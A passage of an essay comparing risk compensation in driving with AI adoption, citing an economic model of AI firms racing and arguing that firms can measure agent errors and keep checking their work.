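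AI companies also have less to gain from caution than drivers do. A driver who slows down becomes less likely to die, but an AI company that drops out of the race would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies may keep racing for this reason, even when they expect the result to be bad on balance. In the same model, though, if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too.

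AI use can also grow far more than driving can. A firm that starts to trust its agent might give it ten times as much work, whereas a seat belt doesn't give anyone a reason to drive ten times as far. The car studies are therefore weak evidence of whether AI use would pass the thresholds in the table.

Other differences make compensation less likely. A driver speeds up out of habit and rarely knows how much risk that adds, whereas a firm can count its agent's mistakes and keep checking a sample of payments after the error rate falls. People also can't give up a precaution they weren't taking. If a developer fixes an error that customers hadn't noticed, the customers have no reason to use the product more or check it less, so nearly all of the safety gain remains.
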